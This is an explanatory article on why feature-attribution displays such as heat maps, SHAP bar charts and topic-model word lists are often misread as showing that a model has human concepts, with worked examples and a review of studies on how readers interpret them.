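# How people mistake feature attributions for a model's concepts

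## What feature attributions are and how they are misread

A feature attribution is a set of scores showing how much each piece of an input affected one of a machine-learning model's outputs. The pieces may be the words of a review, the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a bank's table. People use attributions to find out why a model classified a scan as diseased or rejected a credit application, because nobody can read the answer from the grids of numbers that make up the model. The scores are useful, but a reader who sees that part of the input mattered may mistakenly conclude that the model has a concept of that part.

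A program names the species of bird in a photograph. An engineer computes an attribution for its answer and overlays the scores on the photograph as colour, which is brightest around the beak. Many people who see this will say that the program knows what a beak is.

The same thing happens with words. Historians run programs over newspaper archives too large for anyone to read and get back lists of words. One such project, "Mining the Dispatch" at the University of Richmond, covered nearly 1,400 issues of a Civil War newspaper. *"Mining the Dispatch" digital history project uses text-mining to analyze themes* (eCampus News, 2012) described it as a way to analyse the themes that dominated the paper. As an invented example, suppose a program returns the list *flour, price, bushel, market, scarce, bread*. A historian will think of food shortages before finishing the list, and from then on will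 say the program found that theme, although it returned only six words and the historian inferred the theme from them.

Both readers may turn out to be right, but nothing on either screen establishes it.

### Features, concepts and representations

A *feature* is one piece of a model's input, such as monthly income on a credit application. In a photograph, each pixel is a feature, or each small patch if the method works on patches.

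*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines a *feature attribution* for a model f and an input x with d features as a list of d numbers, φ(f, x), that divides the credit or blame for the prediction f(x) among the features. This requires something to compare with, so most of the methods the paper surveys divide the difference f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a reference input such as an all-black image or the average applicant. The changed input that a method compares with the actual one is called the *contrast case*. People make similar comparisons when they talk about everyday causes. How much they blame the rain for a late train depends on whether they have a dry day or a snowy one in mind.

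A *heat map*, or saliency map, is an attribution drawn as colour over an image or a text. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists the forms attributions take for each type of data. For an image, a map shows each pixel's contribution. For a sentence such as "the movie is not that bad", shading on each word shows that word's contribution. For a row from a table, the attribution is a list of values, which software usually draws as a bar chart.

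A *concept* is a category that applies across many cases, whatever the particular pixels or words. "Beak" covers a parrot's and a heron's, in profile or head-on, in a photograph or a child's drawing. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes concepts as human-understandable properties of inputs, such as textures, shapes or object parts. It formalises a concept as a function c that assigns every possible input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Many functions fit this formula, including the share of a picture that is green. To be the concept *beak*, a function must also give values that agree with what people would call a beak, over the whole range of inputs.

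*Representation* is the hardest of these words to define. In *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) found no single definition that they would all accept. In the loosest sense, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Stricter senses require that the information be in a form that later steps could use, or that later steps do use it. Claims about what a model "knows" need the stricter sense, so here a representation is an internal state by which a model encodes something about its input and passes it on to later steps.

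*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows why the distinction matters. A self-driving car with debris on its camera passes a 20 km/h sign, and its software encodes a limit of 50. The sign influenced the car's speed, so an attribution that marked the sign would be correct, but a reader would naturally suppose that the software had registered a limit of 20.

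### Three claims that run together

Go back to the bird. Say the classifier gives the photograph a score of 0.90 for "goldfinch", and covering a patch around the beak with grey brings the score down to 0.50. (The numbers are only for illustration.) The patch gets a high attribution. People then tend to slide through three claims as if they were one:

1. *The pixel claim*: changing these pixels changed the score.
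2. *The part claim*: the part a person would name there, the beak, changed the score.
3. *The concept claim*: the model has the concept of a beak.

Only the pixel claim describes the method's output, and even that claim is shorthand. Some methods change the input and rerun the model, while others calculate an effect from quantities inside the model. The result always depends on the contrast case.

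Moving from the pixel claim to the part claim requires an assumption about what in the patch affected the model's output. The patch contains a beak, but also some cheek feathers, a sharp edge between dark and light, and perhaps a bit of sky. The grey square that replaced them is also a new object in the picture. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) explains that the map shows "where" the important region is but not "what" characteristics the model extracted from it. Its example is a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The map highlights the head, in particular the black eye and a red stripe, but a viewer cannot tell from it whether the colour of these features was decisive, or their shape, or both.

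Even if the part claim is true, and the beak moved the score while the feathers and sky did not, the concept claim does not follow. The model might be responding to any small orange cone, in which case the tip of a carrot would have the same effect and a heron's long bill would have none. An attribution φ(f, x) belongs to one input x, whereas a concept is a function over all inputs. A model has the concept if some internal state tracks that function from case to case. In the notation of Kůr and colleagues, the model first turns x into an internal state h(x) and then computes its prediction from h(x). The concept claim is about h(x) for a great many different inputs, so a heat map that scores the pixels of one input is not enough to support it.

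People who build models make this leap too. *Deep Learning Multi-Modal Melanoma Detection* (2025) compares a skin-cancer classifier's heat maps for one benign and one malignant lesion. It says the best model appeared to look mainly at differences in the lesions' borders, and connects this with the ABCDE checklist that dermatologists use for diagnosis. The paper calls the model more reliable because "it is dissecting the image similar to how a dermatologist would." That passage contains all three claims: the colour lay in certain places, a person would call those places the border, and the model therefore examines borders as a doctor does. The model may well do so, but heat maps of two lesions are very weak evidence of its method.

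Feature attributions are harder to misread in this way for tables than for images. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) point out in *Semantic match* that a single pixel value means nothing by itself, whereas a column in a patient's record has a known meaning. If systolic blood pressure gets the highest score, it is clear what the score refers to, and the part claim needs little interpretation. With an image, they write, we do not know whether the AI recognises the same kidney shape or beak that we do. They also note a limit to the advantage of tables. Two kidney measurements, eGFR and serum creatinine, can together indicate a stage of kidney damage. "Kidney damage" is then a pattern over columns, just as a beak is a pattern over pixels. A clinician who sees both measurements marked and concludes that the model has recognised kidney disease is again making the concept claim. Text falls between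 tables and images, since some words carry their own meaning and others get it from context.

### Unsupported is not the same as false

*Over-attribution* means crediting a model with a concept or an understanding that the explanation shown does not establish. The model may still have the concept. Someone who sees the highlighted beak and concludes that the classifier has a concept of beaks may be right, but the highlighting does not establish it.

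This needs saying because warnings about heat maps easily harden into a different claim, that models have no concepts and only match pixels. A heat map does not support that either. In the woodpecker example, Achtibat and colleagues went on to examine individual channels inside the network, collecting for each one the image regions where it mattered most to predictions. Some channels turned out to respond to things that a person could name, and the researchers called two of them "red spot" and "black eyes". So something rather like a part concept was there all along. The plain map did not show it, and finding it took a different kind of analysis. (The names came from the researchers' own "subjective understanding" of the examples, as they acknowledge, so a human reader was supplying words at this stage as well.)

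Conversely, if the colour falls on a branch and leaves the beak dark, the beak had little effect on this output according to this method. The model might still represent beaks and use them on other photographs.

### How a topic's word list differs

The newspaper program in the opening example is a *topic model*. Its word lists describe something different from highlighted words, though people discuss the two together because they look similar.

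The simplest topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), assumes that a collection contains a fixed number of patterns of word use, called *topics*, and that each document mixes them in its own proportions. *Topic Modeling and Digital Humanities* (Blei, 2012) formally defines a topic as a probability distribution over terms. Every word in the vocabulary gets a probability, and the list usually shown for a topic contains only the most probable words. The probabilities are model parameters estimated from the whole collection. The list does not explain any particular output, and it has no contrast case.

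A heat map describes one output for one input, so a different photograph produces a different map even though the model hasn't changed. A topic model's word list for a topic is the same for every article and changes only when someone fits the model again. You could compute a real attribution for a topic model by deleting a word from one article and measuring how much the article's share of the "food" topic changes. The words with the largest effect in that article might not be the ones at the top of the topic's word list.

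A word list is more reliable than a heat map in one respect, because it shows a pattern that is in the model, and a heat map may not. But the list's heading comes from a person. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) makes this point about company reports, where the analyst interprets the word distribution and the model does not discover a ready-made heading. The headings people choose are often sensible because, as Blei observes, terms that frequently occur together tend to be about the same subject. But the field's vocabulary hides the fact that people chose them. In *Mining the Past*, Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and colleagues write of uncovering "hidden themes" in newspapers, and Blei himself writes of discovering themes before he adds that interpreting them is still the scholar's job. According to Schmidt, in *Words Alone*, humanists value topics because they take them to describe things that resemble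 "concepts," "discourses," or "fields." Hulden's chart of newspaper topics is clearer than most, because its caption includes the words "Topic labels by author" to show who chose the headings.

So the word list and the heat map leave different gaps, and in both cases the person looking at the display supplies the meaning.

### Who reads these displays, and what a wrong reading costs

Someone who misreads a feature attribution can wrongly predict what the model will do on other inputs. Jacovi and colleagues therefore count an explanation as successful if the picture of the model that a person forms from it is consistent with the further behaviour the person sees. In their example, a model rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and "Mexican" is marked as the influential word. One reader concludes that the model responds to countries and expects it to treat "Indian"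 the same way. Another concludes that it responds to kinds of food and expects the same for "fish". The attribution is consistent with both interpretations, so a reader who chose the wrong one will find out only by seeing how the model rates later reviews.

Credit applicants see feature attributions as bar charts. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes a reader who correctly identifies the features that counted most, but wrongly infers that increasing a feature with a negative contribution would improve the result. The bar only compares the applicant's current value with a reference value, so it doesn't show the effect of any other value. An applicant who acts on this inference may spend months changing the wrong thing. The reader's mistake is an *out-of-scope inference*, a conclusion that the explanation cannot support. Over-attribution is another kind of out-of-scope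 inference, but it differs from this mistake because it credits the model with a concept.

Clinicians see feature attributions as both tables and pictures. A device in use at the Amsterdam University Medical Center, which predicts adverse outcomes after a patient leaves intensive care, lists the top contributing features, coloured by whether they raise or lower the risk. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that practices using AI on chest X-rays already treat saliency maps as a quality check. A map can mislead clinicians when it highlights something they recognise. In *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) imagine a clinician who sees build-ups of fat in the liver highlighted, knows fatty liver as a metabolic condition, and assumes that the model has learned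 to detect it. That assumption can raise the clinician's trust in the model and change patients' care. If the model was responding to some texture that happened to accompany the fat in that scan, the clinician will also trust it for patients whose scans lack that texture.

An attribution map that looks wrong is easier to use safely than one that looks right. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a review, advises pathologists to be suspicious when the map highlights tissue folds, background or scanner artefacts. Following that advice mostly requires knowing only which pixels the model's output depends on. If a cancer score depends heavily on a fold in the tissue, something probably needs checking, whatever concepts the model has.

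Scholars usually use their interpretation of a topic as a step in an argument. A researcher labels a topic, plots its share of the archive by year and interprets a rise as a change in what people cared about. That inference can be wrong because, as *Arabic Financial NLP* notes, a topic full of audit terms may reflect how annual reports are laid out rather than a shift in an institution's priorities.

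Buyers of software are perhaps the least protected of these readers. Cinà and colleagues note in *Semantic match* that some attribution methods are now default tools in widely used cloud machine-learning services. This makes it easy to put a heat map in a sales demonstration. A buyer who sees the colour land on the right object may conclude that the product recognises such objects in general, and expect it to do so with other cameras, in other light and at other sites, even though the map came from a single image.

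## Working out what an attribution supports

What a reader can conclude from an attribution depends on how it was calculated. Most of the dozens of attribution methods use masking, gradients, a simple model fitted locally, or Shapley values. These methods can give different scores for the same prediction even when none of them is mistaken. It helps to start with a kind of model for which almost nobody needs them.

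### A model that is its own explanation

Suppose a program rates reviews by counting words. Each word has a fixed weight, and the program multiplies weight by count and adds everything up:

score = b + w₁ × count₁ + w₂ × count₂ + …

If "dull" has a weight of −2 and appears twice, it contributes −4, which fully accounts for the word's effect. The same weight applies in every review, so each additional "dull" lowers the score by 2. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) says of models like this that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". But even a complete account of the program's arithmetic gives no reason to credit it with a concept of dullness, because the account shows only a number stored next to a string of letters.

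Even here, the scores depend on the contrast case. The sum above compares the review with an empty one. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, compares it with the average review, and for a linear model with independent features it gives each word a score of weight × (count − average count). If "great" has a weight of +2 and appears 0.5 times in an average review, a review that never uses the word gets −1 for "great". A bar chart of the scores will then include a word that isn't in the text. The score is correct, because the review uses "great" 0.5 times fewer than the average review does.

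A deep network doesn't have one fixed weight per word. A word's effect on the output depends on the other words, through a long series of steps, so a list with one number per word is a summary that leaves something out.

### "Not good", scored three ways

Here is a very small example of what gets left out. A sentiment model gives each text a score for how positive it is, and these (invented) numbers are its scores for every combination of two words:

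| Text | Positive score |
|---|---|
| no words | 0.5 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

The table completely describes the model's behaviour on these words, but an attribution for "not good" has to compress that behaviour into two numbers, one for each word.

*Masking*, or occlusion, removes a feature, runs the model again and records the difference. Without "good", the score rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so "good" gets −0.3. Without "not", it rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so "not" gets −0.8. For a photograph, the software slides a blank patch across the picture and records the difference at each position. Each score gives the effect of one edit, which anyone can repeat. But the scores need not add up to the effect of removing all the features together. Here they total −1.1, although the model's score for "not good" is only 0.4 below its score for no words. On images, the scores also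 depend on the size of the patch. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a comparison of masking choices for flood detection from radar images, describes earlier work in which changing the size of a grey patch shifted the focus of the heat map. A larger patch removes more things together, and their joint effect may not resemble their separate effects.

*Local surrogate models* are simple models that imitate a complicated one near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best known example. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, with random words deleted or random patches of the image greyed out, and runs the complicated model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the attribution.

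For "not good" there are only four copies to fit. If each missing word halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting linear model assigns −0.07 to "good" and −0.57 to "not". If all four copies weigh the same, it assigns +0.05 and −0.45. So the sign for "good" depends on a setting that decides how much nearby copies count. The equal-weight model also misses each of the four true scores by 0.175, because no linear model can reproduce them. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the simple model fits and showing that to the user. They also point out that the choice of features limits what can be explained. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because every patch is sepia.

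*Shapley values* come from a 1953 formula for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features join one at a time, in every possible order. The method records how much the output changes when each feature arrives, and averages those changes over all the orders. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in S are present. With two words there are two orders, so:

φ(good) = ½ [v(good) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(not)] = ½ (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ (0.1 − 0.4) = **+0.05**

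φ(not) = ½ [v(not) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(good)] = ½ (0.4 − 0.5) + ½ (0.1 − 0.9) = **−0.45**

For d features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, so in practice SHAP software usually samples them, or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

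The two Shapley values add up to −0.40, the difference between the model's output for "not good" and its output for no words. This property is called *completeness*, and it is a large part of the method's appeal. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that take the form of a sum, only Shapley values satisfy completeness and two other conditions. The first is that a missing feature gets a score of zero. The second is that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

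Now look at the sign. "Good" gets +0.05, which a chart would draw in the favourable colour. Yet adding "good" to "not" lowers the score by 0.3. The positive value appears because half of the average comes from an order in which "good" arrives first and raises the score by 0.4, as it would in a one-word review that nobody wrote. Writing the table as a formula, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, shows where the trouble lies:

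score = 0.5 + 0.4 × good − 0.1 × not − 0.7 × (good × not)

The −0.7 comes from the two words together. Shapley values score only single words, so each word gets half of it: "good" scores 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05, and "not" scores −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45. All of this model's handling of negation, which a reader would most want to know about, is in the −0.7, and nobody could recover that number from the two scores.

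| Method | "good" | "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | −0.30 | −0.80 | −1.10 |
| Linear surrogate, closer copies weigh more | −0.07 | −0.57 | −0.63 |
| Shapley values | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order of importance). Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreement is evidence about the model only when the methods use the same contrast case and remove features in the same way, and that otherwise it reflects those choices.

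### Gradients

A *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes very slightly. This suits pixels, which can get a little brighter, but a word can't be slightly present, so for text the software takes gradients with respect to the numbers that encode each word inside the model. Gradients take little computation because one backward pass through the network gives the rate for every feature.

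The weakness is that the output may have levelled off. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. As x goes from 0 to 1 the output climbs from 0 to 0.993, but at x = 1 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.034. Judged by its gradient, the feature that produced nearly all of the output looks irrelevant. *Integrated Gradients* fixes this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

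IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope for feature i along the path)

In the example this gives 0.993, the full difference, so Integrated Gradients is complete in the same sense as Shapley values. Many of the blurry heat maps in medical papers come from a related method, Grad-CAM. It scores positions in a late layer of the network, and the software enlarges the result to the size of the photograph, so the colours are not scores for individual pixels.

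### What the sign of a score means

The trouble with "good" would not arise in an *additive* model, whose output is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, explain that additive models are the only ones in which each SHAP value depends on its own feature alone. In such a model, a plot of SHAP values against age has the same shape as the effect of age on the prediction.

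Their counterexample is a model that predicts heart disease. When the SHAP values for age are plotted against age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients, they rise. But when they increase this patient's age and keep everything else fixed, the predicted risk falls. The plot is correct, but it leaves out changes in the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, which can also change with age. Günther and colleagues propose checking this by varying the age of every patient in the group and drawing the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction as a band around the plot. The plot is a fair guide to how age affects the prediction for patients like these if the band is narrow, but not if it is wide.

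Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result for methods that are complete and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear roughly means that in an additive model, each feature's score comes only from its own part of the sum. When one feature changes a little, one model's output might rise and another's might fall. For any two such behaviours, a moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks, contains models of both kinds with exactly the same attribution for that feature. In the worst case, someone who has only the attribution can do no better than guess which behaviour the model has.

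In a model with a single feature, that feature's SHAP value is f(x) minus the average output. It measures how far the model's output at x is above or below average, but doesn't determine whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases from x.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and tried to predict from attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients and LIME did better on some simple tables, but no method beat chance by much on images. The image result is less worrying because the features were single pixels, and hardly anyone needs to know what one pixel does. The table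 result matters more because people do need to know about features such as income, for example when a loan applicant wants to know whether earning more would help.

They advise settling such questions by running the model many times on changed inputs. For "not good", this takes four runs, and the table of results is more informative than any of the attributions.

### Two models with the same heat map

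Over-attribution involves a different loss of information. For example, two hypothetical classifiers are given a photograph of a bird with a hooked yellow beak. Model A outputs 0.9 if the patch around the beak contains a hooked shape and 0.1 if it doesn't. Model B outputs 0.9 if the patch contains yellow and 0.1 if it doesn't.

| What is in the patch | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| hooked yellow beak (the original) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
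| grey square | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| grey hooked beak | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| yellow leaf with no hook | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| plain yellow square | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Greying out the patch lowers both scores from 0.9 to 0.1, so the patch gets an attribution of 0.8 in both models, and their heat maps are the same, with a bright spot on the beak. A reader will say that either model looks at the beak. If the patch is the only feature, its Shapley value is also 0.8, because there is nothing to average.

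Two more photographs distinguish the models. Making the hooked beak grey lowers B's score but not A's, and replacing the beak with a yellow leaf lowers A's but not B's. Each of these edits removes either the beak's colour or its shape, whereas the grey square removes both.

Neither result shows that the model has a concept of a beak, since model B would also respond to a lemon and model A might also respond to a coat hook. To find out what either model encodes, researchers would need to try many more pictures and test its internal activity, for example with concept vectors.

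### Dependence on the contrast case

In the last row of the table, the software masks the patch with plain yellow instead of grey. A's attribution is still 0.8, but B's is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the beak is dark on B's map even though B responds only to yellow. The contrast case contains the same yellow, so B's output doesn't change. Any complete method that treats the patch as one feature will give this result, because its score must equal the change in output.

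Integrated Gradients has the same limitation at the level of pixels. Its formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the difference between a pixel's value in the input and in the reference image. If the reference image is all black, every black pixel in the input gets an attribution of exactly zero. A bird's black eye would therefore be blank on the map, however much the classifier depended on it.

There is no colour that means "nothing here". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the choice of reference image to what it means for a feature to be missing, and examines the assumptions behind each choice. Sarpong and Commey give a small example, a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, evaluated at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients attributes ½ to each input. With (1, 0) as the reference, it attributes 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂,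 even though the model and its output are the same.

For tables of data, what a SHAP value means depends on how the method fills in missing columns. Suppose a bank's table lists each customer's income in both dollars and euros, and the model uses only the dollars. One version of SHAP fills in a missing column with values from other customers, whatever the remaining columns contain. It gives the euro column zero credit, but it runs the model on made-up customers whose two incomes contradict each other. Another version fills in the missing column with values that fit the known ones. Since the euros reveal the dollars, it splits the credit equally between the two columns, even though the model never uses the euros. Sarpong and Commey call these versions *interventional* and *conditional*, and advise always stating which one a chart shows.

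The choice of reference image matters much more for some methods than for others. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored several methods on 500 photographs, using a benchmark of how well a map picks out the influential pixels. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black reference image, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph, while the paper's own method stayed between 0.314 and 0.345. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found that switching between plain-coloured references changed its method's scores for locating the object by at most 8.4%. These are real improvements, but an average score can stay steady while individual maps change. The benchmarks also depend on a choice of reference, because they often work by deleting or restoring pixels. *Back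 to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods on such tests is highly sensitive to what replaces the pixels.

A contrast case also brings in the model's behaviour on inputs between it and the real one. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) tested this with a function of two inputs that was flat except for one bump. They moved the bump in a circle around the contrast case and measured the attribution at a fixed, distant input. The Integrated Gradients scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line between the two points. Murphy and Shrestha call such effects "shadows". For a photograph, the intermediate points are half-faded images unlike real photographs, and part of the colour on a heat map may come from how the model handles them.

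The contrast case can be chosen to fit the question, so it isn't a defect to remove. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains classifications of microscope slides, and for a slide with a tumour it takes the reference from slides without one. The scores then show what separates the slide from healthy tissue, which a pathologist might want to know.

### What to ask for, and what to conclude

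Sarpong and Commey end their survey with a ten-item reporting checklist, which they offer as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. Several items ask for technical detail such as sample sizes and random seeds. For someone who has to judge a heat map or a bar chart, these are the most useful:

- *Which output do the scores explain?* A map for "goldfinch" is not a map for "bird".
- *What counts as a feature, and what did the software do to the scores before drawing them?* A map of absolute values hides which regions lowered the output. In tables, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping ages into custom brackets can change how high age ranks among the reasons for a decision.
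- *What is the contrast case, and how does the method treat a missing feature?*
- *Does the map change when someone replaces the model's learned weights with random ones?* If it hardly changes, it can't be a good guide to what the model learned.
- *Which known failures apply here?* In their sample report on a credit model, Sarpong and Commey disclose that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71, which affects how the scores divide credit between them.

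A study could satisfy all ten items and still offer no evidence about concepts. The survey leaves out methods that look for concepts because they examine something different.

Sarpong and Commey list three causal claims that they have seen in published papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. They reject all three unless the writer adds strong assumptions. That seems too strict for the first claim when the method is masking, because editing an input and rerunning the model is an experiment on the model, and the edit did cause the change. The third claim treats a score for the model as a fact about the world. If "uses a walking frame" gets a high score in a model of hospital stays, taking away the frames will not send patients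 home earlier. Some causes can't appear in an attribution at all. In the self-driving car example from Jacovi and colleagues, the car leaves the road because of a bump that its software never registered, so no score for any part of the camera image could point to it.

| Claim | Example | Does an attribution support it? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on this output | "This patch affected the goldfinch score." | Usually, relative to the stated contrast case. A zero does not rule influence out, and conditional SHAP can credit an unused column. | Edit the patch in several ways and rerun the model. |
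| Direction of change | "A higher income would raise the score." | Only if the model is additive, or nearly so for similar inputs. A masking score covers the one edit that produced it. | Make that change and rerun the model. |
| General rule | "The model relies on this in every photograph." | No. The scores belong to one input. | Test many inputs, including some chosen to break the rule. |
| Cause in the world | "Walking frames lengthen hospital stays." | No. The scores describe the model. | An experiment, or a defensible causal model of the world. |
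| Concept | "The model knows what a beak is." | No. Models that respond to different properties can share a map. | Vary shape, colour and setting separately, then test the model's internal states. |

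## Anticipating what readers will add

Someone looking at a heat map is trying to explain behaviour, and nearly all their practice at this has been with other people. They treat the heat map much as they would treat a person's account of a decision, and fill in whatever such an account would normally contain. These habits are predictable enough that a designer can list many of the likely misreadings before showing the heat map to anyone.

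### The parts of an ordinary explanation

Jacovi and colleagues use the example of a man who robs a bank to introduce the "folk concepts" with which people explain behaviour. His illness, which was expensive to treat, is a *representation cause*, something in the world that affected how he saw his situation. His belief that he needed money is the *internal representation*. A faulty alarm, which explains why the robbery succeeded but had no effect on his motives, is an *external cause*. Each explanation also implies a contrast case. Explaining the robbery by his illness, for example, implies that if he had been well, he would not have needed the money.

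A feature attribution identifies a cause in the input, such as a word or a patch of pixels, but not what the model internally represented it as. It often omits the contrast case too, especially for text, where the display seldom shows what the method replaced a word with.

Readers fill in what an attribution leaves out by imagining how they would have interpreted the same input. If an attribution marks the pronoun "she", they may assume the model used it as a sign of gender, when the model used it only to find the person it refers to. Technical training doesn't remove the habit. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which both computer science students studying AI and people without that background credited AI systems with human-like mental abilities.

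Jacovi and colleagues base their framework on an argument from psychology. They worked out what each of four families of explanation method leaves unstated, but didn't test their diagnoses on readers. Interviews by Xuan and colleagues provide some support. The nine lay people they questioned rarely concluded that a chart lacked the information they wanted, and instead filled the gap with their own assumptions.

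### Which review exposes the wrong guess

One reader of the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" guessed that the model responds to countries, and another guessed that it responds to kinds of food. Jacovi and colleagues suggest replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" or "fish". Only "fish" can distinguish the two guesses, because "Indian" refers to both a country and a kind of food.

The reader who guessed food and the reader who guessed countries will both expect "Indian" in "Best Indian I've ever had!" to raise the rating as "Mexican" did, because Indian is both a cuisine and a nationality. Only the reader who guessed food will expect the same of "fish" in "Best fish I've ever had!"

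The model might also follow a rule that neither reader is likely to think of, such as responding to the single word "Mexican" or to a capital letter on the second word. The table shows whether the replacement word would raise the rating under each rule.

| The model responds to | "Best Indian…" | "Best fish…" | "Best Tuesday…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| countries | yes | no | no |
| kinds of food | yes | yes | no |
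| the word "Mexican" only | no | no | no |
| a capital letter on the second word | yes | no | yes |

Someone who tried only the first two reviews could mistake the capital-letter rule for a concept of countries. Readers tend to guess rules based on meaning, because they would have used meaning themselves. Whoever tests the display therefore has to add rules that don't depend on meaning to the list.

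### Highlights read as somebody's intention

Readers may also assume there is intent behind highlighted text, because the highlighting they have seen was usually done by people. A student marks a passage to summarise it, and a lawyer marks one to support a case. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that people attribute this kind of intent to a model's highlights too, and call this *social attribution*.

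Readers are likely to take the highlighted words as either a summary or evidence. If they see a summary, they will assume that the words contain everything that informed the decision and that the model chose them before deciding. If they see evidence, they will assume that the model decided first and then looked for words to support its answer. Either way, they will assume that the highlighted words would be enough to produce the decision.

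The summary reading can mislead even in systems that seem to guarantee it, where a selector picks out words and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and to pick the kind of words people give as reasons. So it passes on "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". The predictor used only the highlighted word, but the selector chose that word because of "Iran", which it left unhighlighted.

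Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the pattern of highlighting could carry information apart from the words. They trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. For one system that sorted news stories into four categories, the classifier was right 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that the pattern contained information about the answer that no reader would look for, though they acknowledge it doesn't prove that the predictor used the pattern.

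Their remedy is to reverse the order. The model first predicts from the full text, then the selector looks for words that lead to the same prediction by themselves, and the system checks that they do. Readers who take the marked words as evidence for the prediction are then right, though those words may not be all the evidence.

Readers may take the highlighted words as the model's summary of the text or as its justification for the output, but neither reading fits an ordinary attribution well. The software calculates the scores after the prediction, so the model didn't work from the highlighted words as a summary. Usually no one has checked that those words alone would produce the same output, either. Both readings encourage people to credit the model with concepts it may not have, because a person can't summarise a text or justify a judgement about it without understanding some of it.

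### Feeling that one understands

People tend to think they understand how a bicycle works or what causes the tides until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for it in people using a SHAP display.

The display was a table of 16 loan applications, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Red cells held values that raised the predicted risk, blue cells held values that lowered it, and stronger colour meant a larger SHAP value. Participants could load other applications or invent one and see its prediction. Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part with a moderator present, and 107 crowd workers took part online.

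Everyone explored the shaded table, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and then saw how they had done. The online group began with an extra stage in which they saw predictions without shading. After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features and 7 included how feature values interact. These were the average ratings:

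| After this stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without shading | not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

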